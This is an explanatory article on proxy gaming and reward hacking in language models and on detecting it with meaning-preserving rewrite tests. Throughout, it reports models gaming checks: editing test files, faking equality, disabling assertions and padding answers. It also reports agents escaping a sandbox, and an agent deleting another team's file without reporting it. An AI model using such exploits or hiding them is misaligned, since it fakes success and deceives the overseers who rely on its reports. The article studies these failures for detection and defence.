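# Proxy gaming in language models and its detection by meaning-preserving rewrites

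## What is proxy gaming, and why might rewording expose it?

A language model games a proxy when it raises a score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Suppose a company trains a model to summarise long reports for its staff. Nobody has time to read every summary during training, so a second language model acts as judge and rates each one from 1 to 10. The judge gives bulleted summaries about one point more, whatever they contain. Training reinforces whatever the judge rates highly, so the summariser soon writes almost everything in bullets. Its average rating rises from 6 to 7, but the staff learn no more from the summaries than before.

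One way to catch this is to rewrite a bulleted summary as prose, keeping every fact, and have the judge rate it again. If the rating falls to 6, the extra point was for the bullets. A meaning-preserving rewrite changes the wording, format, order or names but leaves the task and its correct answer the same. An invariance test applies such rewrites and checks that the behaviour or the score stays the same. The example combines two quantities, and separating them helps explain what a falling score proves.

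### The proxy and the goal

The proxy, J, is the score that an evaluator, here the judge, gives to an answer. The intended goal, H, is how well the answer does what the people who set the task want. J is easy to compute for any answer, but H is usually slow or expensive to measure, which is why J is used. A language model draws its answers from a probability distribution, so J and H should be compared by their averages over many questions and answers, written E[J] and E[H]. Proxy gaming is a change in behaviour that raises E[J] without a matching rise in E[H]. In the summariser's case, E[J] rises by one point and E[H] does not change.

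The natural standard for "matching" is the gain in H that came with a point of J before anyone optimised for J. If summaries that scored 7 used to be somewhat more useful than summaries that scored 6, a model whose average rises from 6 to 7 should have become that much more useful, and any shortfall counts as gaming. Gaming therefore comes in degrees, and a model can improve at a task and game its proxy in the same stretch of training. The definition does not require intent, and the summariser can end up writing bullets without any notion of a judge.

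### Goodhart's law

The general observation is older than modern AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The usual form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

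Mathematically, the adage is only sometimes true. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak version, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that which version applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, particularly on its tail. If very large errors are extremely rare, a very high score is still mostly a sign of quality. But when the errors have a long tail, the highest scores tend to belong to answers the evaluator has badly misjudged, and a search for high scores will find those answers. The summariser is a weak case if its bullets are merely no better than prose, and a strong one if they leave out the reasoning that connected the facts.

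*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways a measure can fail, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. One of them, regressional Goodhart, requires only an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets tall players, some of whom play badly. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes behaviour out of the range where the correlation held. In adversarial Goodhart, the model manipulates the proxy itself.

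The summariser's gaming is an example of the remaining mechanism, causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with the length of answers. Length and quality may be correlated because informative answers tend to be long. An evaluator then learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting for its scores produces longer answers that are no better. Length here is an incidental cue, a feature that raises J but not H. Bullet points are another example. Rewriting tests are meant to detect gaming that relies on such cues.

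### Overlapping names

The literature has several names for proxy gaming, and papers define them differently. When the proxy is a training reward, the usual name is reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two names as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses reward hacking for what happens during training and specification gaming for what a finished model does in use.

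The terms "evaluator gaming" and "grader gaming" emphasize whatever gives the score. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "grader gaming" for cases where a model exploits a gap in an evaluation's automatic scoring, for example by disabling the assertions that would have caught a faulty program. It distinguishes this from "solution contamination", where a model obtains the answer, such as from an online walkthrough.

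"Proxy gaming" refers to any case in which a score rises and progress toward the goal does not keep up, even if no training is involved. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes three routes: updates to a model's weights, selection among its outputs, and revisions to a prompt that is reused across tasks. If the company in the example left its summariser unchanged, generated twenty summaries of each report and kept the one with the best rating, its staff would still end up with bullet points.

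### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It concerns policies, a policy being a rule that fixes the probability of each action in each situation. Every setting of a language model's weights yields one. A proxy and a goal are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

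E_π[J] < E_π′[J] and E_π[H] > E_π′[H].

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, so raising the proxy score within the set never makes the real outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, while one that counts only the attic is hackable. On the attic-only proxy, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. Roughly, a proxy can leave things out without being hackable as long as they do not together outweigh any single thing it counts.

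Even with care, this condition usually can't be met. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main theorem: if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that some policy can be adjusted slightly in every direction, then either an unhackable proxy ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or one of the two is constant and so rates every policy the same. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions rank policies differently, some direction raises one and lowers the other, and a small step in that direction is a hack. For finite sets of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, apart from a degenerate case. But a language model's weights can shift by tiny amounts in a great many directions, so it is closer to the open set than to a short list of policies.

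Nearly every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, so a proxy's being hackable is very weak evidence that any particular model has hacked it. Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more forgiving definition, for proxies that correlate with the goal under some reference policy, such as the model before optimisation. In the formal version given in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true goal than the reference policy did. Both definitions require H to fall. They therefore exclude the bullet-point summariser, whose summaries are no worse than before, even though its extra point is worth nothing to the staff. Proxy gaming includes it because the test is whether there is a matching rise in H.

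### What produces the score

Three kinds of evaluator matter for language models. The first is the reward model, a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to give the preferred answer a higher score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on average, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the reward model's weakness to compressing many different human values into one number. An authoritative tone or a tidy format that reliably won approval in the training data can keep raising the score regardless of the answer's content.

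An AI judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare answers. It needs no extra training for this task and costs far less than a panel of people. It also has blind spots and stylistic preferences, which influence what a model trained on its judgments learns to do.

A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects an answer by fixed rules, for example by running code against a set of tests or comparing the final number in a piece of mathematics with the known result. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's result as the reward. Wang and colleagues point out that most verifiers check only the outcome, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same full reward as a proof. RLVR can therefore be gamed, though people often assume it is safe because the verifier's result doesn't depend on subjective judgment.

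The judge in the example gives different scores to equally good summaries, whereas a verifier that checks only outcomes gives the same score to answers that differ in quality. Rewriting can expose either error, but each requires a different rewrite.

### The inference behind an invariance test

The argument starts from an answer y that has already earned a high score, and goes as follows.

1. The score J(y) may rest on how well y does the task, on incidental cues, or on some of each.
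2. A tester turns y into a rewritten version t(y), which changes a suspected cue and keeps the meaning. Since the meaning is the same, H(t(y)) = H(y).
3. If J(y) rested on the task alone, nothing it rested on has changed, so J(t(y)) = J(y).
4. If J(t(y)) is clearly lower, the difference J(y) − J(t(y)) is what the cue was worth.

The advantage of this approach is that the tester only needs to know that H stayed the same, which is often much easier to establish than how large H is. For example, a person can confirm that two summaries contain the same facts without judging how good either one is.

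The fourth step shows that the evaluator gives too much credit for a cue. Showing that a model is gaming the evaluator takes one more comparison, because an evaluator might favour bullets even if the summariser uses them no more than it ever did. In gaming, the model uses the cue more because the evaluator rewards it. The tester therefore also has to look at how the model wrote before it was exposed to the evaluator, or how it writes for one that rewards different cues.

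The inference holds only under three conditions, the first of which is that the rewrite keeps the meaning. If the prose version of a summary drops a figure that the bullets contained, the judge is right to mark it down, and the lower score isn't evidence that the judge favors bullets. Testers therefore need an equivalence check, which confirms that the rewrite didn't change the meaning.

The rewrite also has to alter the cue that the model exploits. A tester who suspects the summariser of using flattering vocabulary might replace words with synonyms inside each bullet. If the summariser is exploiting the bullet format instead, the rating stays at 7 and the summariser passes. Some ways of gaming work equally well after any rewording, so this method cannot detect them.

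Finally, rewording exposes gaming only if nothing else is making the behaviour unstable. An AI judge can give the same summary a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. A model that barely got a question right may get it wrong when it is reworded, even if it wasn't relying on a cue. Brittleness is dependence on wording that comes from limited skill or chance rather than from optimising a proxy, and on a single example it looks just like gaming.

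These conditions guard against both false alarms and missed cases. A model's score can fall even when it isn't gaming a proxy, either because the rewrite changed the meaning or because the model is sensitive to wording in general. If the rewrite leaves the cue in place, a model that relies on it can keep its score and go undetected. A score that holds up after one rewrite therefore rules out reliance only on the cue that rewrite removed.

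### Where to apply the rewrite

A tester can reword the question and have the model answer again. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, whose label should not change when a tester replaces a word with a synonym that carries the same sentiment. Because the model produces a new answer, this version of the test examines the model's own behaviour. It is also the version in which proxy gaming is easiest to confuse with brittleness, because everything that makes the model's answers vary can affect the result.

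Another option is to keep the question the same and rewrite the answer before the evaluator scores it, as in the summariser's case. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests AI judges this way by changing only the layout of a response, paraphrasing the response, or changing its length while keeping the same facts. The model being judged does not run again, so any change in the score comes from the evaluator.

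The least obvious place to reword a problem is inside the check that grades the answer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) give models facts about toy trains and ask for a rule that explains which ones go east. In their smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it carries a red car." A model can also just list the directions, with train0 going east and train1 going west. A verifier that only checks whether each train gets the right direction accepts both answers. The test checks the same answer again on a copy of the problem in which train0 and train1 are renamed t1 and t2 and the colours are unchanged. The rule still picks out the right train, but the list fails because it mentions train0, which doesn't exist in the copy.

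In this last version, two of the conditions are almost guaranteed to hold. Renaming objects consistently throughout a logic problem doesn't change its structure, and a fixed program gives the same verdict every time it runs. The remaining question is whether the names were the cue. This version has a narrow range of use, since few tasks outside logic and programming have names that can be swapped so cleanly. For example, a checker can't be expected to still work after the objects in a summary of a court judgment are renamed.

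### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers worked out the logic of these tests long before language models existed, because they needed to check many programs whose correct output nobody knew. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, consider a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, no one can easily tell whether the path it returns is the shortest. But if the network has no one-way links, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the start and end, run the program again and compare the two distances. In their example, a faulty program reports a distance of 34 from c to a. That looks plausible, but the reversed query can reveal the error because the fault is likely to affect the search differently when it starts from the other end.

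The same conditions applied in that example. Swapping the ends is a valid rewrite only if every link runs both ways, because one-way links would make it a different question. Chen and colleagues chose their new test cases with particular programming errors in mind, much as a tester of language models has to guess which cue a model is using. They built these cases from tests the program had passed, which engineers at the time mostly set aside as uninformative. In proxy gaming, passed tests are the suspicious ones, because the model may have passed by relying on the cue.

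Language models often have no answer key to be tested against, because their output often has no single correct form. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied metamorphic testing to them on a large scale in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, implementing 36 metamorphic relations and running about 560,000 tests on three models.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought the term "invariance test" to language processing in *Beyond Accuracy*, which presented CheckList, a method and software tool that borrows openly from metamorphic testing. They tested commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, mostly on tweets addressed to airlines. Replacing one place name with another, such as Cuba with Canada, should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative, but it changed the classification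 in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases, depending on the system. The commercial results date from November 2019 and describe systems far weaker than current ones. They still illustrate brittleness well, since it is hard to see how treating Cuba and Canada differently would have raised any of these classifiers' scores.

CheckList pairs invariance tests with directional tests, which change the meaning of an input and check that the output changes accordingly, or at least does not move the wrong way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should never make its predicted sentiment more positive. Google's classifier failed 34.6% of these tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* includes a similar test for AI judges, which inverts the meaning of a response and checks that the verdict flips.

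An evaluator that gives every answer a 7 passes every invariance test. It is also trivially unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, as any constant reward is. A steady score under rewording is therefore evidence of a sound evaluator only if the score also changes when the meaning changes.

Gaming and instability are separate properties, and all four combinations occur.

| | Changes after the rewrite | Stays the same after the rewrite |
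|---|---|---|
| **Gaming** | A list that labels each train by name passes the check, then fails once the trains have new names | A coding model disables the assertions in a test and passes, however anyone words the task |
| **No gaming** | A sentiment classifier changes its verdict on a tweet when Canada replaces Cuba | The rule "a train goes east if it carries a red car" passes under any set of names |

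## How do language models come to game a proxy, and how often do they do it?

Most proxy gaming begins in training, when an evaluator accepts a bad answer and the next update makes similar answers more common. In RLVR, each round of training has three steps.

1. The model generates several answers to the same question.
2. The verifier scores each answer 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it does not. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, and the result is the answer's advantage.
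3. The program adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

The third step uses only the score, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts is reinforced as strongly as a right one. An AI judge or a reward model gives finer scores than 0 and 1, but the steps are the same. If bullets add a point to the score, bulleted answers will tend to have a positive advantage.

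### A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are correct, 35 are wrong but accepted, and 665 are rejected. The average score is 0.335, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.665 and each rejected one −0.335.

The effect of the 35 accepted wrong answers on training depends on whether they have anything in common. If the verifier errs at random, every kind of wrong answer scores 0.05 on average and correct answers score 1, so training favours correct answers. But if the 35 are all programs that print the outputs the tests check for, and the verifier always accepts such programs, this trick scores 1, the same as a correct solution.

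In the simplest case, training removes the rejected answers and keeps the accepted ones in their original proportions. The trained model then passes every time, with a correct answer in 300 out of 335 cases (89.6%) and the trick in the other 10.4%. It uses the trick three times as often as before, but 10.4% of its passes were already wrong before training, so a pass is still as likely to be correct. The model reproduces the verifier's errors, and its real performance rises in proportion to its score. Gaming, in the sense used here, begins when the share of passes that are wrong grows.

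The same verifier does much more damage on a question that the model can hardly solve.

| | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 30% | 2% |
| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Pass rate | 33.5% | 6.9% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 10.4% | 71% |

Real training also changes the proportions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) note in *Wrong the Same Way* that if each question had its own parameters, the more common of two accepted answers would increase its lead over the rarer one. The gap between the logarithms of their probabilities would grow at a rate proportional to (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V), where π₁ and π₂ are the two probabilities and V is the pass rate. If the trick and the correct solution are each a single answer, training would favor the correct one on the easier question and the trick on the harder one.

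### The forms gaming takes

The tricks a model can learn depend on what its evaluator fails to check. With an AI judge or a reward model, they include padding and formatting, like the summariser's bullets. When the score comes from people's approval, or from a reward model trained on it, flattery can also raise it. If people rate an answer that agrees with them above one that corrects them, the model learns in training to agree with mistaken users and praise weak work, which is usually called sycophancy.

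In programming, the evaluator is usually a set of tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a benchmark around two ways to pass tests without solving the problem. The model can write a program that stores the expected output for each test input, or it can edit the test files. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) left three subtler gaps open in a Python test program. Python lets programmers define what "equal" means for their own objects, so a solution can return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. A solution can also end the test run early, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests work.

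Models also attack the systems around a test. The evaluation group METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had exploited bugs in its scoring code and subverted the setup of its tasks. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so they had not simply misunderstood what users wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a much larger case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

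A model can also leave a check intact and meet only its literal requirements, as in the train problems where a list of directions passes in place of a rule. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this in small, text-based grid worlds. Each world has an observed reward and a hidden one that measures what its designers wanted. In one, a short route leads through a hazardous area and a supervisor is sometimes present. All four models tested took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one.

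These prompts did not mention the goal, the rewards or any safety rule, so ignorance may explain some of the gap. In another world, where the goal was to complete laps of a track, stating the goal raised the hidden score of Qwen3-235B-Instruct from −9.1 to 22.0. Çağatan and Zhao point out that the reasoning version of the same model scored 48.4 without being told the goal. A stronger model can therefore work out the task, but that doesn't show that the weaker one was gaming it. Their training experiments are better evidence of gaming. When they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward, that reward rose while the hidden one failed to improve or got worse. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before trying the safer one.

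### Does RLVR amplify gaming or only inherit it?

Researchers disagree about how much a verifier's errors matter. Some think RLVR is robust to them, and that a trained model games its verifier only in ways it already did before training. Li and colleagues cite a result by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye that verifier noise of up to 20% lowers validation reward by less than one point. They also cite Zhang's comparison of leaky and hardened test suites, which suggests that the base model already wrote the wrong programs that the trained model writes. Others think RLVR amplifies gaming. Khalifa and colleagues found that a trace of contaminated training data was enough for reinforcement learning to amplify gaming, and Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors can stall training or make it collapse.

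Li and colleagues propose that the answer depends on how many questions a trick works on. A model uses the same weights for every question, so an update on one question also changes its answers to others. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer equally often on every question, and the verifier accepts it on a fraction u of them. If V is the pass rate, that answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V elsewhere. The average push on it is

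u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

The wrong answer therefore becomes more common if u is above V and less common if u is below V. The verifier's overall error rate does not appear in the formula. With a pass rate of 50%, for example, a trick that works on 60% of questions spreads, and one that works on 40% dies out. Once the pass rate rises above 60%, the first trick starts to die out too.

This calculation leaves out several other effects of an update, which Li and colleagues found to be about as large. They therefore tested the idea on a model small enough for them to compute everything exactly, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. Each of the 64 questions had 100 possible answers. The verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer per question, and they varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer. The error rate stayed the same throughout.

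Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and 12.8% of the answers that passed were wrong. Training cut that share to 2.5% and raised accuracy to 97.4% when every question had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 questions shared one accepted wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% after training, and accuracy reached 84.0%.

That 16.0% is weak evidence of amplification on its own, because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was below the starting value. But when the learning rate was three times as large, the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Wrong answers accepted on only one question still became rarer at that rate, though even larger learning rates amplified both kinds of wrong answer. The experimenters also gave each question its own copy of the transformer, so that updates on one question could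 not affect another. The number of questions sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference, which is good evidence that shared weights cause the effect.

The most useful result for someone repairing a verifier is a comparison of two patches that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. One removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every question, and the other removed wrong answers that it accepted on only one question each. The first patch left the model 8 points more accurate than the second at the lower learning rate and 38 points more accurate at the higher rate. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the training scores would not have shown which patch was worse.

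A common defence is to penalise the model for drifting from its original version. When Li and colleagues made this penalty strong enough, the share of passes that were wrong stayed at its starting value. But for tricks that worked on one question, training without the penalty would have reduced that share, so the penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The experimenters planted the wrong answers in the model's earlier training, and each shared error was always one identical string. Real exploits are more varied. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagree because some involved errors specific to one task and others exploits that work on any task, such as editing the test file. They have not tested this on the models in those studies.

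### Measuring the damage exactly

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a program can compute every answer's true reward, meaning how well the answer meets the intended goal. They wrote access policies, which are rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role or the tool involved. A model must explain a decision by citing the features behind it. The features allow only 124,416 combinations, so a program can list every minimal set of features that settles a decision and check the explanation against that list. The true reward is high when an explanation cites all the features in one such set and few irrelevant ones.

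The experimenters then made seven faulty verifiers, each wrong at one stage of this calculation, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two figures for one setting, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True reward at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Better explanations |
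| Checks that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Checks that no needed feature is missing | 0.692 | Padding |
| Checks only the decision, "allow" or "block" | 0.714 | Learning stops |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 | Small loss |
| Misreads each feature at random, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | Worse explanations |
| Misreads each feature at random, 30% of the time | 0.641 | Worse explanations |
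| Treats similar features as one | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Uses an AI judge to read the explanation | 0.865 | No harm |

Padding is the clearest case of gaming among these results. The verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it could not penalise extra ones, and the model learned to cite nearly every feature. One late explanation cited eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell below its starting point, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law.

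Random noise of 15% or more also lowered the true reward, but the noisy verifier's score fell even further, so the model was not gaming it. When the verifier checked only the decision, almost every answer soon passed. All the answers in a group then had the same score, so their advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes before training. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The verifier that checked whether the features were enough did so 21% of the time, and the one that merged similar features 3% of the time. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that tended to score explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that tended to score them too low. An overgenerous verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the model can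 learn, whereas a harsh one mostly fails to reward good answers.

The effect was smaller in ten further runs, which used different software and two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. Training with the verifier that rewarded padding always gave worse results than training with the exact one, and the difference was clear in seven runs. The gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the experimenters could not explain why it was smaller. Phi-3.5-mini gamed the verifier only after more preliminary training had made it better at the task.

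In both studies, a verifier's error rate seems to be a poor predictor of how much gaming it will cause. In the multiplication experiments, the number of questions sharing an error explained 43% of the variation in one measure of gaming, while the error rate explained 12%. Random errors give a model nothing consistent to learn, so the noise-tolerance results and the amplification results can both be right. However, neither study trained a near-frontier model, and the results on capability give no reason to expect stronger models to game less during training.

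### What a model learns before gaming appears

Beigi and colleagues looked for signs of gaming earlier in training. They trained open-weight models on programming problems, using the tests with three gaps described above, and scored the same programs on a complete set of tests not used in training. In their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, the pass rate on the tests with gaps rose to 86%. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

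At regular points in training, the experimenters showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what gap in the tests would let it through. Two AI judges rated the replies. The model could assess correctness from around step 27, predict whether the tests would accept a program from around step 47, and explain the gaps from around step 103. Sustained gaming, which the study defines as gaming in at least 25% of answers at two checks in a row, began only at around step 164.

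The replies also helped forecast gaming. Some versions of the model gamed the tests less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions. Twenty steps later, they were gaming 37% of the time. Versions that already gamed 15% to 30% of the time but did poorly on the questions reached only 25%. When the experimenters removed the patterns of internal activity associated with these abilities, gaming fell by 26 percentage points and ordinary coding accuracy barely changed, so the abilities probably help cause the gaming. The experimenters chose the three exploits in advance, and the forecast may work less well for an exploit that nobody has thought to ask about.

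The model's written reasoning also changed. At step 40, when the model discussed programs that exploited a gap, it defended them as correct solutions 82% of the time. By step 200 it did so 14% of the time, and in 74% of cases it wrote that the program was wrong. A model can therefore start gaming a test before it shows any sign of distinguishing the test from the task.

Training on tests that can be exploited doesn't always produce gaming this quickly. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier, and trained Qwen 3 models on them, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Across many variations of the training, the models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent gaming turned out to be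 genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the incomplete tests had missed.

EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models that learn to cheat on one problem do not readily cheat on others. To check, it trained models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%.

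The design of the problems may also matter. Beigi and colleagues used one test program with the same three gaps throughout, while EleutherAI distributed 26 exploits across its problems. If Li and colleagues are right, an exploit that works on few problems should spread slowly or disappear. Nobody has tested that explanation on these two sets of problems.

### How often current models game their tests

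The broadest recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. The score on its reward-hacking benchmark is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

Gray Swan's benchmark counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it. This fits proxy gaming well, because free space was only a proxy for what the agent's users wanted. But crossing a boundary does not always raise a score, so the benchmark's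 definition of cheating is somewhat wider than proxy gaming.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models in the test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

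Other tests give quite different rates. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. In experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, though agents rarely cheated when working alone.

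User reports add varied examples of proxy gaming, but they don't give a rate because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, describing incidents that nobody has verified. An AI classifier labelled 328 of the complaints as sycophancy, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, with some complaints in more than one category.

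Any measured rate also depends on what the test can detect. Efroni (2026) argues in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. The benchmark instead plants exploits in its tasks, and a program can detect when a model uses them. Gabor and colleagues found an AI judge highly effective, but only in unambiguous cases. Planting exploits makes it clear whether a model used them, but does not detect the use of exploits that the designers did not foresee.

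### Why a low rate leaves the cause open

A model may cheat in only 1% of runs because it reliably tries to do what users want. Or it may have failed to find the exploits, or its developers may have trained it against similar ones. It may also be reward-seeking, meaning that it works honestly because it expects its grader to reward honesty, and would act differently for a different grader. All of these can produce the same benchmark score, but they lead to different behaviour when the situation changes.

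Models sometimes behave well for the wrong reason. In one of the grid worlds, the hidden reward measured whether a model let itself be switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum, but when Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect and walked into it. In a different case, EleutherAI's version of Qwen 3 32B rarely used exploits by default but found about a third of them when asked.

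Beigi and colleagues tested whether removing the gaming also removes the abilities behind it. They took a model that was gaming its leaky tests about 40% of the time and started rewarding it on the complete tests instead. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%. Yet the model's replies still showed that it could recognise wrong programs, predict that the leaky tests would accept them and explain why. After 80 steps, the experimenters switched back to the leaky tests, and gaming returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

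## How is a rewriting test built so that its result can be trusted?

Most of the work in a rewriting test is ruling out reasons other than proxy gaming for a changed score. The tester has six things to do.

1. Choose the cue to vary.
2. Generate rewrites that change it.
3. Check that each rewrite kept the meaning.
4. Collect answers to the originals and the rewrites under the same conditions.
5. Compare the changes with a baseline, such as repeated runs on the original wording.
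6. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) documents most of these steps in enough detail to serve as a worked example. The benchmark, published in May 2026, measures how much a model's verdict on a mathematical statement depends on how the statement is worded. It does not test for gaming, but such a test needs the same steps.

The benchmark starts from 103 theorems in Mathlib, a mathematics library written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. GPT-4o rewrote each theorem in up to eight ways, for a total of 657 rewrites. Nine models answered TRUE or FALSE to every original and rewrite: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. None is among the strongest models of December 2026. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below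 come from the first edition, which used 50 of the theorems.

### Choosing a cue and writing the rewrites

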